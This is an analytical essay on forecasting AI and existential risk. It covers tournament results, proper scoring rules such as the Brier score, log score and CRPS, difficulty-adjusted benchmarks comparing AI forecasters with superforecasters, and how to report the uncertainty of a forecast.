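The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short-run and long-run forecasts from the same people, partly to learn whether short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various long-term risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

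So the tournament's record gives us no reason yet to side with the more worried or the less worried participants. But it doesn't establish that skill fails to carry over, because the most and least accurate groups of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

Noise in the scores also pulls a correlation towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of score variation that reflects lasting skill. If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1. With 169 participants, the standard error is about 0.08, so the result would be hard to distinguish from zero.

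Many of the resolved questions were about energy, carbon capture or weapons, and someone who is good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may know little about AI. A score based only on the AI questions would favour the domain experts, who underestimated progress by less than the superforecasters did, but it would rest on four closely related outcomes. A person could also be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

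More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence for the experts' forecast, which made it nine times as likely, but a no would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast, which made it 1.09 times as likely (99% against 91%). Other questions cover labour force participation in rich countries and the software industry's share of US GDP, which would test forecasts of AI's economic effects.

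The 2030 results should also show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction. If they do, the evidence will still come from one group of people in one period, and a single surprise about AI could determine the outcomes of many of the questions.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

We have little evidence about how accurate forecasts are when they look decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds forecasting research, points out that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score, and that the data needed to check the others may no longer exist.

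Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored one of the exceptions. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives average Brier scores.

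| Topic | Years ahead | Always predict no change | Always predict the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

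The base rate is how often these events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in 1997. Forecasters still did better than they would have by giving the base rate as their forecast every time, even 25 years ahead. Experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

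This is good evidence that some long-range forecasts contain information, but it comes from a small and favourable sample. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose topics that change slowly, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period calm, whereas AI is much harder to forecast.

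Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and accuracy declined about two and a half times as fast on borders. Short-run accuracy may therefore be a useful guide to long-run accuracy when both sets of questions are about the same subject, but two topics are too few to be sure.

The 1997 group also forecast the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

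| Horizon | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war occurred, so the experts have been more accurate so far. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing who was more accurate doesn't change the long-range estimate. The persuasion tournament had the opposite problem, because its participants disagreed about the long run but were about equally accurate in the short run.

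The experts' lead also depends on how history happened to turn out. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can run them many times. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing automated forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that can be replayed from the same starting point. Such tests can show whether a forecaster handles probabilities well, but not whether it understands the future of AI.

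Forecasts of the same risk at several horizons can also be checked against each other. A steady risk of 10% over five years should be 19% over ten years and 41% over 25, because the chance of avoiding it is multiplied by 0.9 every five years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer horizons by less than this. The experts on nuclear weapons came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. The formula is less useful for AI because the risk may be concentrated in a few years, but the forecast probability should still never fall as the horizon lengthens.

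### Scoring people on other people's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward accuracy when no outcome will be available. An organiser divides people with strong track records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to try hard to get the right answer, your best guess at their median is your own best guess at the truth.

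Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. The group will settle on the careful answer only if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the work, and if careful people tend to reach the same answer.

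The method also discourages people from using private information. An employee of an AI company who knows about an unreleased model would do better to ignore it, unless the other group is likely to know too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

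To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, a little under four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to compete for $100 prizes on Brier scores, to compete on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to enter a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. In standard deviations of the lottery group's scores, where lower is better, the median accuracy scores were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. When they scored people's full ranges instead, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51.

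Reciprocal scoring motivated people about as well as scoring them on outcomes, but the experiment doesn't show whether the consensus would be right about 2100. Anyone can look up current oil prices and temperatures, so careful people will reach similar answers for good reasons, but there is no comparable data on extinction.

The persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an easy way to guess what others will say. Estimates could then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

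LEAP has also asked panelists to predict each other's answers. For one question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which LEAP's report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the report to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

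A panelist's probability for a scenario can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The predicted share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 24% of the panel to choose rapid progress. Both answer 24%, though their own probabilities for rapid progress are 20% and 0%. At least one respondent later admitted to misreading the question, so nobody knows how many of the answers were probabilities.

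LEAP asked panelists to predict the vote because anyone can count the votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. Also asking panelists for their own probabilities would have solved the problem.

In 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. This time the answers are clearly probabilities, but they still depend partly on how well panelists expect the panel to judge whether AGI exists.

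### Should unscored probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable theory. Scientists have both for asteroids, since they can infer the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, but forecasters have neither for extinction from AI. The estimates also vary widely. In the persuasion tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

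Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned about legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens people, and it owes them a better reason than a guess. They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

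They don't think a good track record would solve the problem, because scoring can hardly detect overestimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better Brier score.

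That number is so large mainly because the two forecasters predict different events, most of them not rare. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand events would be enough. The cautious forecaster would say 1% every time, which implies that ten of the thousand would happen, but only about five would. So we can detect overestimates of rare events if we have enough of them. For AI we don't have a thousand comparable events, and it isn't clear that skill at forecasting other rare events would carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar events is therefore stronger than their point about scoring.

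Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy. She works for Metaculus, so she has a stake in the question. She argues that probabilities complement scenario planning and make people accountable, because we can track who predicts AI progress well. The accountability argument works for near-term milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting. It works less well for extinction, at least while the tournament shows no link between accuracy and beliefs about risk.

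Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, although the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. They argue that P(doom) estimates are too poorly supported to justify restrictions.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a better objection, that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. They say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies should also have to help if it is high.

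A government can sometimes decide whether to adopt a safety measure without knowing whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.1% as much as the catastrophe. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2%, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both put it higher than that. If the measure cost 1% as much as the catastrophe, the threshold would be 2%, and the two medians would lead to opposite decisions. The government would then need to know which estimate is more accurate, and nobody can score them.

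Another reader points out that a single probability of extinction doesn't tell a government what its own actions would change. A forecaster might give a low number because they expect strong safety measures, so a low number doesn't show that the measures aren't needed. Karger and colleagues' second study avoided this problem by asking two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how many US Covid deaths they expected and, for each of 13 policies or policy packages, how many they would expect if the government adopted it immediately. The difference between the two estimates is the policy's predicted effect. AI forecasters could ask the same kind of question about safety measures, although at most one of the two estimates could be compared with an outcome.

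## Which scoring rules suit forecasts about AI?

People who grade public forecasts about AI usually count hits. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent predictions, five of which had settled by August 2026. Only one of the five came true, so the site reports a success rate of 20%. That prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who gave the radiologist claim a 55% chance was much less wrong than someone who was certain of it, but counting hits would record one miss for each.

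Counting hits also favours safe claims, because forecasters can get a perfect record by predicting only near-certainties, such as that Nvidia will still exist next year. The Prediction Archive, a database that uses AI to collect and grade tens of thousands of predictions, allows for luck by ranking people higher when they have made more predictions. One standard method ranks people by the lower end of the plausible range for their true hit rate, which is about 0.71 for 80 hits out of 100 and 0.60 for 9 out of 10. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, was surprised to rank first, above a colleague who had been more accurate on fewer predictions. But easy predictions still count as much as hard ones, and Tabarrok suspects that some entries are comments on current events.

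"Partly right" verdicts favour vague claims. A forecast that AI agents will transform office work will earn partial credit almost whatever happens, while a forecast that a third of US law firms will use them by December can fail outright. Forecasters can avoid both the vagueness and the all-or-nothing verdict by giving a probability for a precisely defined event. The scorer then needs a rule under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe.

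### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

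The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The second term is the uncertainty of the event. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes the probability is 30%, under the Brier score and two other rules. Lower scores are better.

| Reported probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
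| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |

The absolute error is the gap between the probability and the outcome. It isn't a proper scoring rule, though it looks like a more natural measure than the squared gap. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected absolute error is p + q(1 − 2p). For a forecaster who believes 30%, this is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when they report 0%.

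Propriety is easy to break by accident. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of automated forecasters, adopted the Brier Index in March 2026 because squared probabilities are hard to interpret. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds initially claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper. They withdrew the claim on 5 March after a reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute error.

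The mistake does little harm on ForecastBench. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the ranking stays the same. With hundreds of questions, a change in the Brier score on any one of them also changes the index by a nearly proportional amount. But a tournament that calculated the index for each question and paid prizes on the average would reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence.

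### Confident misses and rare catastrophes

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an overconfident forecaster can still earn a good Brier score. Suppose half of a set of events have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster says 99% and 1%. The expected Brier score is 0.098, only 9% worse than the 0.090 expected from forecasting the true probabilities. But the events that the forecaster called 1% likely happen ten times as often as forecast.

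The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes a confident miss much more heavily. The overconfident forecaster's expected score is 0.47, 44% worse than the honest forecaster's 0.33. The rules differ most for events that most people consider very unlikely.

| Probability given | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
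|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If a catastrophe happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score. Yet a government that believed the 0.1% forecast would have spent perhaps a tenth as much on prevention as one that believed the 1% forecast. The logarithmic score penalizes the 0.1% forecast more heavily, so it is the better measure for forecasts of rare catastrophes short of human extinction.

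Under the log score, the worse forecaster can still be ahead until a rare event happens. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0.1%. If one catastrophe happens in fifty years, their total log scores are 4.9 and 7.0, where lower is better. But there is a 36% chance that fifty years pass without a catastrophe, and then the totals are 1.0 and 0.05, which puts the second forecaster ahead.

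A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty under the log score, which no later success can offset. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used Brier scores because forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% were common in its data, and there was no obviously right way to adjust them. A tournament could avoid this problem by announcing a lowest permitted probability in advance, but forecasters who believed the chance was below that floor would all have to give the same number. For ordinary milestones, such as whether AI will pass some test by December, the Brier score is safer because a single bad forecast can't determine the ranking.

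### Ranges and whole distributions

Many AI forecasts are about quantities, such as company revenue or electricity use. A forecaster can express uncertainty about a quantity with quantiles, values that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. If the outcome y is above the forecast quantile q, the loss is τ × (y − q), where τ is the quantile's level, such as 0.9. If y is below q, the loss is (1 − τ) × (q − y).

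The hypothetical forecaster of AI adoption predicted 32% for year 5, with an 80% range of 29% to 35%, and the outcome was 36%. The table compares that forecast with one that has the same median but a range twice as wide.

| Quantile | Narrow forecast | Loss | Wide forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 29 | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 26 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Median | 32 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 32 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
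| 90th percentile | 35 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 38 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Sum | | 3.6 | | 3.2 |

The wide forecast scores better because it contained the outcome. If the outcome had been 32%, the sums would have been 0.6 and 1.2, and the narrow forecast would have scored better.

The pinball loss is proper because its penalties balance at the true percentile. Raising a forecast of the 90th percentile by one point adds 0.1 to the loss when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.9 when it is above. These effects cancel out on average when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, which is the definition of a 90th percentile.

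The interval score for an 80% range is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. The losses at the two ends of the range add up to a tenth of this score. The narrow forecast scores 6 + 10 × 1, or 16, and the wide one scores 12. Unlike coverage, the interval score penalises ranges that are needlessly wide. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* splits the score into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low. AI forecasters could use that split to learn whether their ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place.

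The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the forecaster's whole distribution. For every threshold x, we ask whether the outcome will be at or below x, calculate the Brier score of the forecaster's answer, and add up the scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of x or less, and the second term is 1 if x is at least the actual outcome y and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster thinks every value from 26% to 38% is equally likely and the outcome is 36%, the CRPS is 2.3 points. A single-number forecast of 32% has a CRPS of 4 points, which is its absolute error. Lower scores are again better, and we can use the CRPS to compare forecasters who gave distributions with forecasters who gave only a number. Twice the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles is nearly equal to the CRPS.

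*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that two large forecasting competitions, M4 and M5, have already used scaled versions of these scores. Numeric questions are also worth scoring separately from yes-or-no questions. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on forecasts about a simulated world, some models ranked well on Brier scores but lower on CRPS.

### Quantities that multiply

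The median forecast of AI company revenue in the AI Digest survey was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. A forecast that was too high by the same factor would have been $57.8 billion. The two forecasts are equally wrong about growth, in opposite directions, but their errors in dollars are $14.4 billion and $27.4 billion. Measured in doublings, both errors are 0.93.

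The scale also affects how skilled a forecast looks. A no-change rule would have repeated the $4.7 billion starting figure that respondents saw. The median forecast's error is 56% of that rule's error when measured in dollars and 34% when measured in doublings.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the CRPS or similar scores for epidemics, and their reasons apply equally to AI. The error in logarithms is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast, and forecasters of a growing quantity mostly disagree about its growth rate. Taking logarithms also keeps the latest and largest figures from dominating the average score. Suppose AI task lengths of 1, 4 and 16 hours each turn out to be twice the forecast. The errors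 in hours are 0.5, 2 and 8, so the last forecast accounts for about three-quarters of the total, whereas on a logarithmic scale each error is one doubling.

Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts of Covid cases and deaths in Europe from March 2021 to December 2022 on both the ordinary and logarithmic scales. On the ordinary scale, models were penalized most for predicting further growth after a peak. On the logarithmic scale, they were penalized more for missing the start of an upswing. The average of all the models ranked first on both scales, but the ranking of other models changed. Many people who follow AI mainly want warning when progress speeds up, so the skill measured on the logarithmic scale is more useful to them.

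Forecasters who want to score on a logarithmic scale must take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished score makes it improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best when the logarithm was taken after scoring. Claiming that the Brier Index is strictly proper is the same kind of mistake. The logarithmic score doesn't require a choice between the original and the logarithmic scale, since the gap between two forecasters is the same on both.

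The ordinary scale is right for some purposes. A company that builds power stations needs to know how many gigawatts a forecast missed by, and a factor of two matters more to it when demand is high. Bosse and colleagues want scores on both the ordinary and logarithmic scales. Logarithms are also a poor fit for test scores that can't exceed 100%, because the difference between 98% and 99% almost disappears even though a system scoring 99% makes half as many mistakes. Forecasters could use the logarithm of the failure rate for such tests, as long as they choose it before the results come in.

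### Dates beyond the scoring date

If we score a forecast only once AI reaches the milestone, by comparing the actual date with the predicted one, forecasters who expect everything early will look better than they are. In 2030, for example, the comparison would leave out every milestone that AI had not yet reached, including the ones these forecasters were most wrong about.

A better method is to ask for the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, and to score each year's forecast when that year ends. The table shows two invented forecasters of an event that happens in year 3.

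| End of year | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Early forecaster's Brier score | Late forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 80% | 15% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Sum | | | 0.40 | 1.54 |

The sum of the yearly scores is the CRPS with years as the thresholds, cut off at the scoring date. Each year's score is proper, so the sum is proper too, provided the scoring date doesn't depend on whether the event has happened. After two years the late forecaster was ahead, with a score of almost zero against 0.20, but two years later was far behind. An early score is fair but provisional, because a forecaster who expected a later date always leads until the event happens. All the yearly scores concern the same event, so even forty years of them amount to one test.

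This method replaces the "partly right" verdict for forecasts that come true late. Suppose someone is certain that an event will happen within a year, and it takes four. If the forecast is checked at the end of each year for ten years, it is wrong in years 1, 2 and 3, and scores 3. A forecast that the event certainly won't happen within ten years is wrong from year 4 onwards, and scores 7. The first forecast gets the lower score because it was closer.

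The logarithmic score can also handle dates. Until the event happens, it uses the probability the forecaster gave to it not having happened yet. After two years, this was 60% for the early forecaster and 95% for the late one, giving scores of 0.51 and 0.05. When the event happens in year 3, the score uses the probability given to that year, 20% and 5%, so the final scores are 1.61 and 3.00. But it gives no credit for being close, so a forecaster who put all their probability on year 4 would have an infinite score, which seems too harsh for missing by one year.

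Either method requires a probability for each year, and many surveys don't ask for one. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that its panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 but give no probability for any earlier year, so the forecast couldn't be scored for over two decades.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

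The term p(1 − p) in the expected Brier score doesn't depend on skill. A perfect forecaster will average about 0.05 on questions with a true probability of 5%, but 0.25 on toss-ups. *An IRT forecasting model* therefore estimates each forecaster's skill and each event's difficulty together, using methods that psychologists developed for exams. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* uses a simpler correction, subtracting the average score of everyone who answered the question and dividing by the standard deviation.

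Subtracting a reference score keeps a scoring rule proper as long as the forecaster can't influence the reference. Dividing one average score by another, as we did when comparing the invented forecaster with the no-change rule, is strictly improper, though Bosse and colleagues consider this largely unproblematic. Tournaments that pay prizes should subtract the reference score rather than divide by it.

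The correction greatly affects rankings. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, the Forecasting Research Institute simulated forecasters of known skill and checked how well several scores recovered their true order. The rank correlation was 0.64 for plain Brier scores, 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question, and 0.91 for the institute's own difficulty-adjusted score. The institute designed both the test and the score that did best, but the Peer score also did much better than plain Brier scores.

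### Head-to-head scores in FutureEval

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which automated forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the outcome ÷ Pro team's probability for the outcome)

If the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. This score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the Pros', so it is proper, and a hard question is equally hard for both sides.

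In the spring 2026 season, the teams shared 99 scored questions on subjects from petrol prices to AI. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. The table gives the bot team's average score per question in each season, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

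| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the eventual outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 59.8%. The bots have closed almost all of the gap in a year, although the change between spring and summer was too small to be significant.

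The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the 95% range for the spring season ran from −4.9 to +2.4. The Pros could have had a lead equivalent to giving the outcome 60% where the bots gave 57%, or the bots could have been slightly ahead. In the summer, four individual Pros still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

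### Difficulty-adjusted scores in ForecastBench

The problem is harder for ForecastBench, because its superforecasters and automated forecasters answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024. Of their questions that have resolved, 57 came from prediction markets and similar platforms, and 521 were generated from datasets such as share prices. The automated forecasters have been answering new questions since then.

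*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the adjustment. The institute subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty of all questions. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from how well all the systems did. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose a forecaster says 80% when the market price is 70%, and the event happens. The forecaster's score of 0.04 minus the market's 0.09 is −0.05, before adding back the average. A forecast of 97% when the market price is 98% gives 0.0009 − 0.0004, or +0.0005. The second forecast has the better Brier score, but only the first improved on the market price.

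In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, made by Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems; and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead, because many of the ranges overlap.

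Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores are two years old and that, with many AI systems competing, one may come out ahead by luck. Its post *Not So Fast* adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in the model's prompt.

Dominus tested how much forecasters added to those prices. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the due date. Only two were clearly better on a simple test: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Neither result survives a correction for running 527 tests, though that correction may be too strict for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters could also see the market prices, so copying prices can't explain why the best machine and the best humans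 are so close.

The adjustment can change a published score even when the forecasters do nothing. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the average difficulty that the institute adds back had risen by more than a third. Published scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, and a track record should include the adjusted score before the average is added back. For the superforecasters on market questions, that score has been about −0.017 since 2024.

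Other evidence also puts the best automated forecasters close to skilled humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament for people and bots, though de Neufville works with a company that makes one. Alexander wrote in November that automated forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on less common ones, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

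Forecasters also made predictions about this progress. In February 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench record by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated the trend in Brier scores and projected parity in March 2027, with a 95% range from February 2026 to January 2028. Extrapolating the trend in the Brier Index, which is curved relative to the Brier score, moved the date to May 2027. Statistical parity, a lower bar than overtaking the superforecasters, came in July 2026, earlier than any of these central forecasts but within the 95% range.

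Head-to-head scores also work for forecasts about AI when two groups have answered the same questions. On the four closely related AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters averaged a head-to-head score of −104 against domain experts, about five times the largest gap between bots and Pros. This means the superforecasters typically gave the actual outcomes about a third of the probability that the experts did.

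## How should the uncertainty of an AI forecast be reported?

People have to use forecasts before anyone can score them. Until the outcome arrives, they depend on what forecasters tell them about how wrong the forecast might be. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster of AI adoption predicts that 42% of firms will use AI next year. The forecaster could express the uncertainty in several ways:

- **A range from past errors:** 42%, plus or minus 3.3 points, because that was the RMSE of the last five forecasts.
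- **A stated distribution:** 42%, with a 10% chance of less than 36% and a 10% chance of more than 50%.
- **Scenarios without probabilities:** 50% if small firms copy large ones, and 38% if they wait.

Past errors come from real forecasts, so an overconfident forecaster can't shrink them. But using them requires a record of earlier forecasts and assumes that next year will be about as hard to forecast as the last few. A stated distribution needs no record and can take account of recent news, but it depends on how well forecasters judge how much they don't know. Scenarios explain what could drive the outcome, but readers have to guess how likely an outcome of 50% is.

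### How often do stated ranges contain the outcome?

The longest record comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have stated probabilities for ranges of growth or inflation since 1968. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* examines 16,559 of the survey's forecasts, as described in the Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

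*Surveys of Professionals*, a less damning review from the Cleveland Fed, calls the evidence on coverage mixed. Several studies found US and euro area forecasters overconfident, but the result depends on the horizon. US forecasters gave ranges that were too wide up to a year ahead and too narrow for the following year. The inflation ranges of four central banks, including those of the UK and Sweden, showed the same pattern.

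In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed took individual forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and divided each squared error by the variance the forecaster had stated. The ratio should average 1. At horizons of one to two years it was between 2 and 4, so the ranges were too narrow by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If errors follow a normal distribution, a range meant to contain 68% of outcomes would contain only 52% at a ratio of 2, and 38% at a ratio of 4. At horizons of less than a year, the ratio was below 1. These estimates are imprecise, and Del Negro could rule out a ratio of 1 only for growth at the longest horizons.

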